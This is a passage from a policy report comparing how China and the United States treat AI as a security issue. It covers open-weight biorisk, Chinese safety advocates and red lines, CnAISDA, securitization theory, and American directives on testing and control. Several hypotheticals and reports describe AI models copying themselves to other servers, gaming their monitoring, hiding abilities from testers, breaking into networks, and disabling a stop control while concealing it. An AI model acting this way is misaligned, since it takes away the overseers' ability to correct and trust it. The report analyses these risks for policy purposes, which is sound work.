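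No routine check stops the compliant model. An assessor might ask it about biological weapons under the heading of terrorism, and it would refuse to answer and pass the test. The duty to file applies to services for the public, and weights that people download and run themselves are not clearly a service. TC260's framework recommends keeping sensitive biological data out of training, but the company may ignore it. Officials could open a national security review of the training data if they knew it contained something of concern. China also introduced new export controls on AI in 2026, though Concordia AI does not expect them to end the release of open weights.

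The compliant model is more capable than anything in the DeepSeek assessment, but such a model is plausible. Concordia AI concluded that V4 Pro may already reduce the knowledge needed for some laboratory troubleshooting and for interpreting DNA and protein sequences. It also found that the model broke safety rules much more often without guardrails, and anyone who downloads the weights can run it that way.

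None of this proves that the compliant model gets through because regulators block the candid one. Regulators could block both, and blocking the compliant model would take little away from the effort to block the candid one. But adding pathogen questions to the chatbot filing would not be enough. The test would have to measure capability and come before the upload, because copies could not be recalled afterward. Z.ai acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people modified GLM-5.3 once the weights were public, Axios reported. The company launched the model before releasing the weights, which left time for such a test, though no Chinese rule required the delay.

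## Chinese experts who argue for frontier safety in national security terms

In April 2026, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, two of China's best-known computer scientists, wrote a statement with foreign colleagues in London calling on governments to require the kind of pre-release test that no Chinese rule required Z.ai to run. Both belong to a small group of scientists, scholars and former officials who have warned of frontier risks for years. When they address the Chinese state, they often phrase their warnings in national security terms.

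### The advocates and their access

Most of these experts work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, which trains much of China's technical elite and has close ties to the government and foreign researchers. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) profile several of them in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*.

| Advocate | Main position | Access to the state |
|---|---|---|
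| Andrew Yao | Tsinghua dean; China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize | Xi praised his work in a public letter in 2024 |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research; former president of Baidu | Foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering |
| Xue Lan | Head of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance | Advises the State Council; chaired the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance |
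| Zeng Yi | Director of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Member of the same committee |
| Gao Wen | Director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state laboratory in Shenzhen | Lectured the Politburo on AI in October 2018 |
| Fu Ying | Head of CISS, Tsinghua's security studies centre | Former vice minister of foreign affairs |

Such access shows that officials respect these experts, but not that officials accept their warnings. Gao gave his lecture about three years before he co-wrote a paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) regards that paper as an early sign that influential Chinese scientists were thinking about catastrophe.

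Concordia AI, which has no such rank, gets its influence from bringing people together. In July 2024 it hosted a forum in Shanghai where Zhang, Gao and Zeng met Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian Turing Award winner.

Some advocates speak bluntly. Yao told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that people had found a way to create "a new species" far more powerful than themselves, and that if they did nothing they would "be eliminated". MIRI quotes Zeng as saying that a superintelligence would see humans as humans see ants. An official could not tell from either statement which ministry should act.

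### From catastrophe to bottom lines

The hardest part of arguing for frontier safety is that there is no agreed probability of disaster. Advocates can invoke bottom-line thinking, the Party's demand that officials prepare for the worst, to ask officials to plan for a catastrophe without first proving that one is likely.

Alignment is harder to express in national security terms. The usual substitute is "safe, reliable and controllable", which covers whether people can direct a system but not whether its goals match theirs. The Carnegie Endowment notes that leaders had long used the phrase in contexts that suggested sovereign control over AI, so officials will recognize it but may not understand what an advocate means by it. Xi used the phrase again in his July 2026 speech, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

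American AI companies had promised to add safeguards once a model reached certain dangerous abilities, and Chinese researchers have recast these capability thresholds as red lines. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a roadmap from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, adds a "Yellow Line" for early warning and a "Red Line" for extreme risks, and presents the Yellow Line as an extension of policies like Anthropic's. Chinese officials know red lines from other fields, such as the minimum area of farmland the country must keep. The term is also stricter than "threshold", because a company may pass a threshold if it adds safeguards, but nobody is supposed to cross a red line.

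Suppose an engineer finds that a new model copied itself to another server in three of 100 trials. She might write in a conference paper that the model had reached a capability threshold for self-replication, that its alignment was uncertain and that the result could be catastrophic. In a memo to a ministry, she might instead write that the model was approaching a red line, that the lab could not guarantee it was safe, reliable and controllable, and that bottom-line thinking required a plan to cut it off. The official could see from the memo which standing instructions apply, but it would not address what the model was trying to do.

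The text that launched CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, refers to "catastrophic or existential risks to humans" in both Chinese and English and calls for scientific consensus on red lines. But the English version calls for "early warning thresholds", while the Chinese calls only for early warning (预警), which does not commit anyone to a specific number.

### An AI Chernobyl

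*From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance* (Weng, 2025) starts from bottom-line thinking. Weng Chunlu is a doctoral student at the Central Party School who studies national security policy and law, and a state-funded project on the rule of law in national security supported his work. He is not an official, and his paper is evidence of what a young scholar at the Party's main school can publish but only weak evidence of what its leaders think.

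Weng complains that other researchers treat AI like any other social risk, where officials watch a danger develop and then limit the damage. He fears an AI "Chernobyl accident" (切尔诺贝利事故), a disaster in which a technology meant to advance modernisation halts it. He argues that people might fail to stop one because AI systems reach conclusions so differently from humans that operators may not understand what a system is doing, and because automated systems act too fast for anyone to step in between a small error and its consequences. A self-driving car may detect a pedestrian, plot a course and brake within a tenth of a second, so if a sensor reading is wrong, the car acts on it immediately.

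He therefore wants designers to treat the worst case, in which AI breaks free of human control, as a threat that is certain to occur (必然发生的确定性威胁). His main rules follow from this:

- Critical AI systems need a physical cut-off, separate from the software, that trips like a circuit breaker.
- Monitors must watch how a system reaches decisions as well as what it produces.
- Cities must keep a simple offline system that can maintain water and power if the main AI system becomes unsafe.
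- Models that can write code by themselves must undergo a "cognitive audit" every month.
- If one region detects an extreme risk, the authorities can freeze the relevant functions of similar systems worldwide.
- Developers remain liable for life if their systems cause extreme harm.

Weng wants to build the rule "self-destruct if out of control" (失控即自毁) into AI. He also suggests that some people in key fields live entirely apart from AI so that it can't learn how they think. He takes this idea from the science fiction novel *The Three-Body Problem* and admits that it sounds like fiction.

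The cut-off and the offline system are Weng's most practical proposals because they work even if nobody understands the model. They would help with a system in one data centre, but not with a model that had already copied itself elsewhere. His other rules are too broad or too vague. Nearly every leading chatbot can now write code, so the monthly audit would cover most of the industry. A worldwide freeze would require China and the United States to trust each other's alarms, and Weng does not explain who would order it. Lifelong liability would be hard to apply because, as Weng himself observes, AI errors involve so many people that investigators struggle to find one culprit. He hopes that outside audits and data tracing will help.

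Weng treats disaster as certain, so he doesn't have to estimate a probability that nobody knows. But this also leaves him no way to decide when a safeguard is too burdensome, since almost any burden is justified if it prevents a certain catastrophe. In practice he does not go that far. He wants safety thresholds to change with conditions in order to balance safety against efficiency, which means they are hardly a bottom line.

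Weng's argument hardly involves foreign enemies. He mentions ideological infiltration once, when summarising another scholar's work on ChatGPT. At least in an academic journal, then, a Chinese author can use the Party's security vocabulary to discuss AI escaping control without presenting it as a political threat.

### Terrorists as a common enemy

The advocates' more diplomatic texts do identify enemies. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, which CISS published in March 2026, contains six essays on the misuse of AI by terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors. The essays grew out of talks in Munich with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation group. CISS does commissioned research for the foreign, science and finance ministries, so officials have some reason to read its work.

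Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, cites a test by the American research organisation RAND in which three models from 2024 gave fairly accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. She wants developers to base release decisions on specific abilities, so they might publish a model with general reasoning skills but restrict one that could help with biological weapons. Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher at CISS, compares the task to nuclear non-proliferation. He accepts that the comparison is imperfect because AI models are commercial products that people can easily copy. But he thinks China and the United States could agree to restrict the most dangerous uses, since neither would have to limit the other's AI development.

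Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell started the International Dialogues on AI Safety in October 2023. The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the meeting's statement in Chinese and English. The signatories predicted that non-state actors with minimal resources would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. They called for thresholds that trigger testing and delayed release, "codified through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". In biology, they proposed giving the authorities early access to the riskiest models, so that developers are not the only ones judging their own work. For open-weight models, they recommended removing dangerous biological material from the training data.

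Loss of control appears only in the closing lines, which present the problems in cybersecurity as a warning about this and other future risks. At the first meeting, in Oxford, the scientists had made uncontrolled AI development their main concern. The emphasis may have changed because models had become much better at hacking by spring 2026. The scientists may also have focused on dangers they thought governments would act on.

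The signatories also cite Chernobyl, but for the lasting damage it did to the nuclear industry. They warn that an AI catastrophe would destroy public trust and waste the technology's benefits. This presents safety as a way to protect growth, which should appeal to a leadership that gives development so much weight.

### Red lines in the laboratory

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI turned the idea of red lines into a procedure with their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework of July 2025. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, a developer whose model nears a yellow line adds protection and oversight before going further. If the model crosses a red line, the developer may have to restrict its development or release. One red line in biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", which testers check for using benchmarks of biological knowledge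 and laboratory skills.

Liu and colleagues first applied the framework in July 2025 and found that no model had crossed a red line. None had crossed the yellow line for cyberattack or uncontrolled AI research either, though the cyberattack result is now well out of date. Most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. That category gives officials a reason to take an interest in the framework, because persuasive models worry those who fear cognitive warfare as well as those who study frontier risks.

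In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a companion framework for models with downloadable weights. In it, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) adopt the existing red lines, which they present as covering areas that "could threaten public safety and national security". They argue that developers should set stricter triggers before releasing weights, because developers cannot monitor the copies afterwards.

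Tse and colleagues deliberately leave loss of control off their list of open-weight risks. They see no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse, and promise to add it if such evidence appears. This is reasonable as a judgement about how likely a model is to resist its operators. It is less convincing about the consequences if it does, since nobody can correct every copy of an open model at once. They recognise this problem for accidents in general, and one of their examples is a model's ability to game the monitoring of its behaviour.

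### How CnAISDA came about

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in Paris in February 2025, is the group's main institutional success. Singer, Elmgren and Guest reconstructed its origins from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. When Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, some of China's leading AI thinkers began to want one for China. By late 2024, groups in Beijing and Shanghai were competing for the role, and people had set up websites in the name of a Chinese institute.

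CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, so the government did not have to choose between them. Its members include Tsinghua, Peking University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Fu Ying presented it in Paris as China's equivalent of foreign AI safety institutes and wrote that it had government support. AI Frontiers later reported that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission had publicly confirmed that support.

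Singer and colleagues found few signs that CnAISDA had power within China. They could not identify any separate staff, research teams or budget, while its British counterpart started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time employees. CnAISDA did not test models, and its website was only in English. Its name also differs by audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues conclude that the government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in international discussions.

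CnAISDA still works largely through its members. In July 2026 it held a closed-door dialogue on frontier safety and critical infrastructure with more than 70 Chinese and foreign participants. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, reports that Yao named misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and the erosion of human thinking as the main risks. The testing methods he presented came from his own team at Tsinghua.

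### Influence or coincidence

An expert's warning that comes before a similar official statement may have influenced it, or both may be responses to the same events. Influence is more likely if the two share distinctive wording, the drafters had time to use the warning, and the expert had a known channel to them.

| Advocacy | Later official text | Gap | Likely influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue's committee calls for AI to be "always under human control" (September 2021) | Global AI Governance Initiative (October 2023); Xi's Shanghai speech (July 2026) | About 2 and 5 years | Probable, on wording |
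| Chinese panellists welcome the idea of a safety institute (June 2024) | Central Committee calls for an AI supervision system (July 2024) | 1 month | Little |
| CnAISDA's launch text calls for early warning (February 2025) | Politburo session calls for monitoring, warning and emergency response (April 2025) | 2 months | Unclear |
| Lu Chuanying asks for existential risk to join the national security agenda (February 2025) | Chen Yixin's *Qiushi* essay (April 2025) and list of six AI risks (September 2026) | 2 and 19 months | None visible |

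The evidence of influence is strongest for Xue, whose committee advised a ministry and published almost the exact phrase that Xi used five years later. But the idea that people should stay in control of machines is common in AI ethics worldwide, so Xi's drafters could have found it elsewhere. The June 2024 panel came too late to have had much effect on the Third Plenum decision, which drafters had been working on since the previous year.

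Singer and colleagues suggest that CnAISDA's circle may have influenced the April 2025 Politburo session. However, monitoring, warning and emergency response are also standard parts of Chinese disaster planning, and the national emergency plan had covered AI incidents since February. Zheng Nanning, the computer scientist who lectured the Politburo that day, is another possible influence. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, he warned three months later that self-improving AI could lead to a loss of control. He may have given the leaders the same warning in April, but the public readout does not mention it.

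Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University in Shanghai, made the most direct attempt to change the agenda. On 5 February 2025 he argued in a journal run by the People's Daily that China should treat existential risk from AI as a national security issue. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* reports both his essay and an April essay by Chen, the security minister. Chen's essay repeated the slogan "safe, reliable, and controllable", which Concordia AI took as a sign of concern about loss of control. The slogan is weak evidence of this because officials had long used it for other purposes. Chen also left loss of control off his 2026 list, which counts against that reading.

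Lu's essay proposed a body to coordinate AI safety between government, industry and researchers, and named the US AI Safety Institute as a possible model. One day later, DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) described CnAISDA. Despite the order of the dates, the essay can't have led to CnAISDA's creation, because the advocates had already spent more than a year building it.

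There is a better case that Zeng recently influenced the CAC. AI Safety in China describes a report he co-led for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. The report named loss of control as a danger, and the CAC's Wang Lihong later put "extreme loss-of-control risk" second on her own list of risks. But by then American companies had reported models breaking out of their tests, and those reports could have worried the CAC even without Zeng's influence.

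Experts can also contribute to official work without getting frontier risks included. *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) reports that two scientists who had written about international AI safety with Sheehan and Singer contributed to the chatbot standards that took effect in November 2025. The main standard still omitted deception and self-replication. According to Geopolitechs, many academic debates on AI governance have had limited influence on policy. The record mostly supports this view for binding duties, but the advocates have had more success in supplying words and institutions that leaders could use once they were ready to discuss the risk.

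### What the language costs

Presenting AI as a threat to national survival, which scholars call securitization, can win attention but reduce openness. If a CnAISDA member found that a new model could help a novice make a nerve agent, it should not publish the recipe, but other labs would need to know that the model failed and how the testers found out. Officials could withhold all of this under a national security label, as they withheld the details of the Didi case. Yao, however, told the July 2026 meeting that safety requires open methods, shared standards and reproducible evaluations, and that nobody can achieve it in isolation.

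In March 2025 a group of legal scholars led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed a partial remedy. They added protection for whistleblowers to their model AI law, including for people who report falsified safety assessments. The model law has no official status, so an engineer who reports a dangerous AI model cannot yet rely on it.

National security language can also limit who takes part. In the CISS essays, the law professor Li Qiang (not the premier of the same name) defines non-state actors to include companies, universities and non-governmental organisations, then writes that such actors can hardly ever use advanced AI responsibly. He presumably had terrorists in mind, but an official who took both statements literally could treat an independent safety group as part of the threat. The London statement has a similar problem. Its English footnote describes non-state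 actors as having the "intent and capacity to misuse AI capabilities", while the Chinese version defines them as people acting without government authorisation (未经政府授权). A volunteer who tests a downloaded model for dangerous behaviour fits only the Chinese definition. The difference matters more because, as Wang (2026) argues in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, the government's plans for AI governance already give little attention to nongovernmental actors.

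Frontier risk can also turn into a foreign threat. Xiao criticises the recent shift from "AI safety" to "AI security", such as Britain's renaming of its AI safety institute, because it draws AI into geopolitical rivalry. Since *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", she has to write "security" as *anquanhua* (安全化), roughly "turning into a security matter". She asks governments to define which AI risks really concern national security, so that an overly broad concept of security does not displace cooperation. Her examples are British and American, but the argument applies equally to Chen's list, in which foreigners cause most of the harm.

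Xiao nevertheless accepts that states will put national security first. She argues that no country can deal with misuse by non-state actors alone, and that cooperating on it could build trust between governments that have little. Lu made a similar case to Alibaba in April 2025, saying that safety remained a promising area for work with the United States despite the growing emphasis on national security. Zheng Lefeng adds that the subject is technical and not very ideological. Advocates probably also have a domestic reason to argue in national security terms, since those who want compulsory tests need a ministry with the power to demand them, and national security gives ministries a reason to act before anyone has been hurt.

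This bargain makes more sense for misuse than for loss of control. Intelligence services can help identify people who want to build a biological weapon, and some secrecy about the methods protects the public. But when a model hides its abilities from its testers, intelligence services have no accomplices to watch. Independent teams are more likely to detect the problem if they test the model in different ways and compare results, which is difficult when few people are allowed to take part and the results are secret.

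## How China and the United States make AI a security issue

Chinese scientists who describe AI as a danger to national security hope to move a ministry to act. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde used the term securitization for the process in which someone presents an issue as a threat to survival and an audience accepts measures that it would normally refuse. The theory applies whether or not the threat is real, so it can help to compare China with the United States. Like China, the United States has given its security agencies a large part in AI policy, although it has no ranked list of security fields.

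### The five parts of a security claim

Suppose a minister tells parliament that an enemy could use a foreign company's equipment to shut down the phone network in a war, and asks for the power to ban the equipment overnight without a hearing. The minister is the speaker and parliament is the audience. The referent object, the thing said to need protection, is the country's ability to defend itself. The threat is the enemy shutting down the network, and the exceptional measure is the ban without a hearing. If parliament replies that the ordinary purchasing rules are enough, the minister's attempt to securitize the equipment has failed.

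*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of claims that AI is a security issue. A threat-based claim names an enemy and calls for urgent, exceptional action. A risk-based claim describes conditions that could lead to harm, often without naming an enemy, and justifies precautions such as monitoring and safety margins.

They labelled passages in 25 American texts from officials, experts and the press. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the president and Congress, 10.67 percent of the labels concerned militarisation and 3.34 percent regulation. For President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the figures were 1.60 and 20.32 percent. They suggest that a body's mission shapes its language, which would explain the wide gap, though the sample is small. China's security minister and the CAC's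 cybersecurity official also list different AI risks, which fits this pattern.

### Zeng's study and an objection to it

Jinghan Zeng, a political scientist then at Lancaster University in Britain, applied the theory to official Chinese texts on AI in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), before chatbots became popular. Zeng argues that the central government securitizes AI to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. The audience here is largely people who carry out policy. A mayor who hears that AI is vital to national security has a reason to pay for an AI industrial park with a weak business case, so the security claim may enable spending and effort rather than a ban.

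Zeng traces China's treatment of AI as a security issue to concern for regime security, great-power rivalry and old anxieties about technological backwardness. He warns that this approach could turn the country's AI industry inward and damage it. China's drive for domestic chips since then fits the warning, but Chinese labs have also won users around the world by giving their models away.

In *ChatGPT as a security threat*, Zeng (2025) describes how the Chinese government, after ChatGPT appeared, worried about both losing the technological race and protecting ideological and regime security. The first worry is a reason to build chatbots faster, while the second is a reason to restrict them.

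One objection is that the theory fits China poorly. It contrasts the open debate and ordinary procedure of normal politics with the emergency that a security claim creates. When twenty fields already count as national security, adding another may change very little. Chinese companies, as the audience for a security claim, also can't vote it down as a parliament can, so it is hard to tell whether they are persuaded or just obeying.

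Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde anticipated part of this when they wrote that some issues, such as dikes in the Netherlands, stay securitized for so long that nobody needs to repeat the argument. Juha Vuori, who applied the theory to China, argued in 2008 that leaders in undemocratic systems also make security claims for other purposes, such as deterring opponents or justifying what they have already done. These replies rescue the theory but make it less useful for prediction, because they allow security claims to serve so many purposes.

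A more practical test is whether the security label lets officials do something they otherwise could not. It did in the Didi case, where the CAC withheld its detailed findings on national security grounds. Chatbot filing, by contrast, is a routine licence with published pass marks. The theory therefore explains China's security reviews better than its everyday control of AI, which works more like permanent risk management.

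### The parts in each country

| Part | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Party leaders, the MSS, the CAC | The president, security agencies, members of Congress |
| Referent object | Party rule, together with development | Technological lead, military advantage, critical infrastructure |
| Threat | Hostile forces using AI against the Party; foreign technology restrictions; more recently, AI escaping control | China catching up; suppliers cutting off the military; AI-assisted hackers; more recently, rogue models |
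| Audience | Officials, companies and researchers | Congress, AI companies, voters and allies |
| Exceptional measure | Security reviews with final decisions and undisclosed findings | Chip export controls, classified tests, cancelled contracts |

The Chinese doctrine names Party rule as the thing to protect, whether the priority of political security is read strictly or loosely. Officials also count falling behind as a danger in its own right, so development belongs beside Party rule. Zhu observes that existing research mostly treats AI either as a tool for national security or as a new threat to it, and thinks neither approach is enough. Many of his examples of AI as a tool are American, including army exercises in which AI systems cut the time from finding a target to hitting it from several hours to less than a minute. President Trump makes the same comparison from the American side in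 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), where he justifies faster adoption partly by what competitors are doing with military AI.

### What Washington wants to protect

The United States has no single referent object comparable to Party rule. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, gives most weight to the technological lead over China. It calls for lighter regulation, more data centres and stricter enforcement of controls on chip exports.

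The US government does not always act as if national survival depended on that lead. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell China Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip but not the newest, and began judging applications case by case, with conditions such as outside testing and a limit on volume. Supporters argue that such sales help American security by keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips, but a government that believed those chips could decide its country's fate would be unlikely to sell them.

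Parts of the audience want to go further than the president. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes hearings in December 2026 at which members of both parties attacked Nvidia's chief executive over the diversion of chips to China. He said he had been unaware of the diversion.

NSPM-11, which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, concerns military advantage. In it, he seeks "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" and tells agencies to obtain the most advanced models quickly, from several suppliers. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system on which American forces depend. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* links these terms to the Pentagon's dispute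 with Anthropic. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, nevertheless uses Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

The memorandum also requires AI systems to be "controllable", a word that Chinese statutes use for technology that foreigners cannot cut off. Trump's definition is closer to what safety researchers mean, since it covers monitoring and correcting a system, but the clause on suppliers reflects the Chinese worry about being cut off. Guarding against a cutoff can make it harder to correct a system. If a model on a military network began to exceed its permissions, its developer might understand the fault best but should have no way to switch the model off, so the government would have to notice the problem and act by itself.

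NSPM-11 replaced National Security Memorandum 25, which Biden issued in October 2024. According to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, the earlier memorandum stressed human rights, civil liberties and privacy. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) criticizes it for imposing burdensome "ideological mandates" and leaving the military dependent on single suppliers.

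### Classified tests for AI hackers

Critical infrastructure became a more prominent concern as models such as Claude Mythos made hacking easier. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about cyber defence. It directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including advanced models where appropriate. It also sets up a clearinghouse for the government and companies to find software flaws and distribute fixes.

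For the models themselves, the order creates a procedure with three main steps:

1. The security agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

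The last step is voluntary, and the order states that this part does not authorise compulsory licensing. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House completed the framework in August, weeks after rogue AI agents broke into companies.

Few people outside the government know what is in the framework. The White House had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement reached that month.

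A Chinese developer can look up what share of test questions its chatbot must refuse, while an American developer has to ask the NSA whether its model is good enough at hacking to be covered. Publishing the American test might guide attackers or help a lab keep its score just under the threshold, but keeping it secret also hides mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, and proposes that federally funded research centres act as outside assessors.

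Observers interpret the two June directives differently. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the government becoming more cautious after leaving companies fairly free to act. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) describes a move from deregulation towards "security integration". Klare's description fits the executive order, but much of NSPM-11 is about adopting AI faster. "Security integration" fits both directives, because they expanded the role of security agencies and placed few new duties on developers.

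### Ideology in American and Chinese rules

The United States has its own rules about ideology in AI. On the day it published the Action Plan, the administration issued the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into the models' answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. Trump's main example of a forbidden dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, so his political views helped to shape the definition of neutrality.

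| | China's Interim Measures of 2023 | US order of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China | Language models bought by federal agencies |
| What is barred | Subversion, separatism, harm to the nation's image and much else | Partisan or ideological judgements that developers deliberately build in |
| Sanction | No legal launch without filing; correction orders, suspension and penalties under other laws | Loss of the contract, and the cost of removing the model |
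| Court review | A company can contest a penalty but cannot have the rules struck down | A supplier can sue over the contract or on constitutional grounds |

The largest difference between the American and Chinese rules is their scope. A US company whose chatbot says unprompted that the president should resign might lose a federal contract, but it can still sell the chatbot to everyone else. Under the order, Washington should hesitate to regulate how AI models work in the private market. A Chinese company cannot legally launch a chatbot that says unprompted that the Party should face competitive elections.

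Purchasing and regulation are harder to separate in practice, because a lab that sells one model to both the Treasury and the public may find it cheaper to change the model for everyone than to make a separate version for the government. Ideology has also entered American security policy. NSPM-11 prohibits national security agencies from developing or using AI to embed ideological bias, among other purposes, and a supplier that repeatedly departs from the memorandum's policies can lose its contracts.

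American officials also treat Chinese ideology in AI models as a security concern. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models through voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates foreign ones. Under the Action Plan, CAISI is to check Chinese models for Party talking points and censorship. That September CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Party narratives four times as often as the American models it used for comparison. The same evaluation covered jailbreaks and the hijacking of AI agents, which are more conventional security problems.

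The two systems also differ in court review. Chinese law allows a company to sue an agency over a penalty, but judges cannot annul a ministry's rules, and the courts work under Party leadership. Data security review decisions are final. In the United States, Anthropic sued after the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures in March 2026, although an appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend a related measure. The dispute concerned military use, not "woke AI", but it shows that an American supplier can challenge a security decision in public and sometimes win, at least for a time.

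### Where loss of control ranks

China's top-level statements address loss of control more clearly than the two American directives of June 2026 do. Xi spoke in July of preventing it, and TC260 made that a governing principle. Executive Order 14409 addresses only cyber capabilities, and its section on offenders covers people who use AI to break into computers. The order does not deal with a model that breaks in without being told to.

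This is a step back from 2024, when Biden's memorandum called for the AI Safety Institute to test frontier models, with their developers' agreement, for the ability to carry out malicious acts autonomously and to automate the development of other dangerous models. The Action Plan, which came between the two, supported research on AI control but called on the government to evaluate frontier models mainly for the dangers of cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. An American national security official in the summer of 2026 could therefore have overlooked loss of control by looking for hostile people, much as Chen, China's security minister, did.

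US policy changed in the autumn, after AI agents carried out break-ins over the summer. On 29 September six companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, signed an agreement with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

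Trump then put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that includes Vance and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), one of the force's first acts was to tell labs to report incidents and rogue behaviour by their models. So an intelligence chief can deal with a danger that involves no foreign enemy.

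The companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and to set standards for their internal controls in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The agreement remains nonbinding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported on 4 December that the parties had not fully defined the "key areas" that the controls must monitor, so an auditor could find every control in order even if the lab had never checked whether its model resists shutdown.

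The strongest binding American rule on AI is a state law. Wu (2025), in *Techno-Federalism*, finds that the states lead AI regulation while the federal government plays a secondary role. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Under the law, these risks include a model evading the control of its developer or user and thereby contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least a billion dollars of damage. The plan must also cover models that a developer uses only internally.

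Developers still choose their own tests, and the maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, a small sum for a company of this size. The law's effect will depend largely on how California applies it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that the state's choices will affect AI governance across the country and abroad. The federal government may interfere, since a December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

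Suppose a lab in San Francisco and another in Hangzhou each have an unreleased research agent that disables its stop control and hides the change from its operators. The San Francisco lab, if large enough, should already have a plan for models that get around oversight. It would have to report the deception to the state of California within 15 days if it happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. TC260's framework describes the problem, but neither the framework nor the chatbot rules would require the Hangzhou lab to have checked for it. If the agent had also broken into someone else's network, ordinary cybersecurity law would apply in both countries.

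China may catch up through the mandatory standard it is drafting for AI agents. Unlike the United States, it already has a licensing system to which a test could be added. CnAISDA is only a partial equivalent to CAISI, since it did not appear to be set up to test frontier models when the Carnegie Endowment examined it in 2025.

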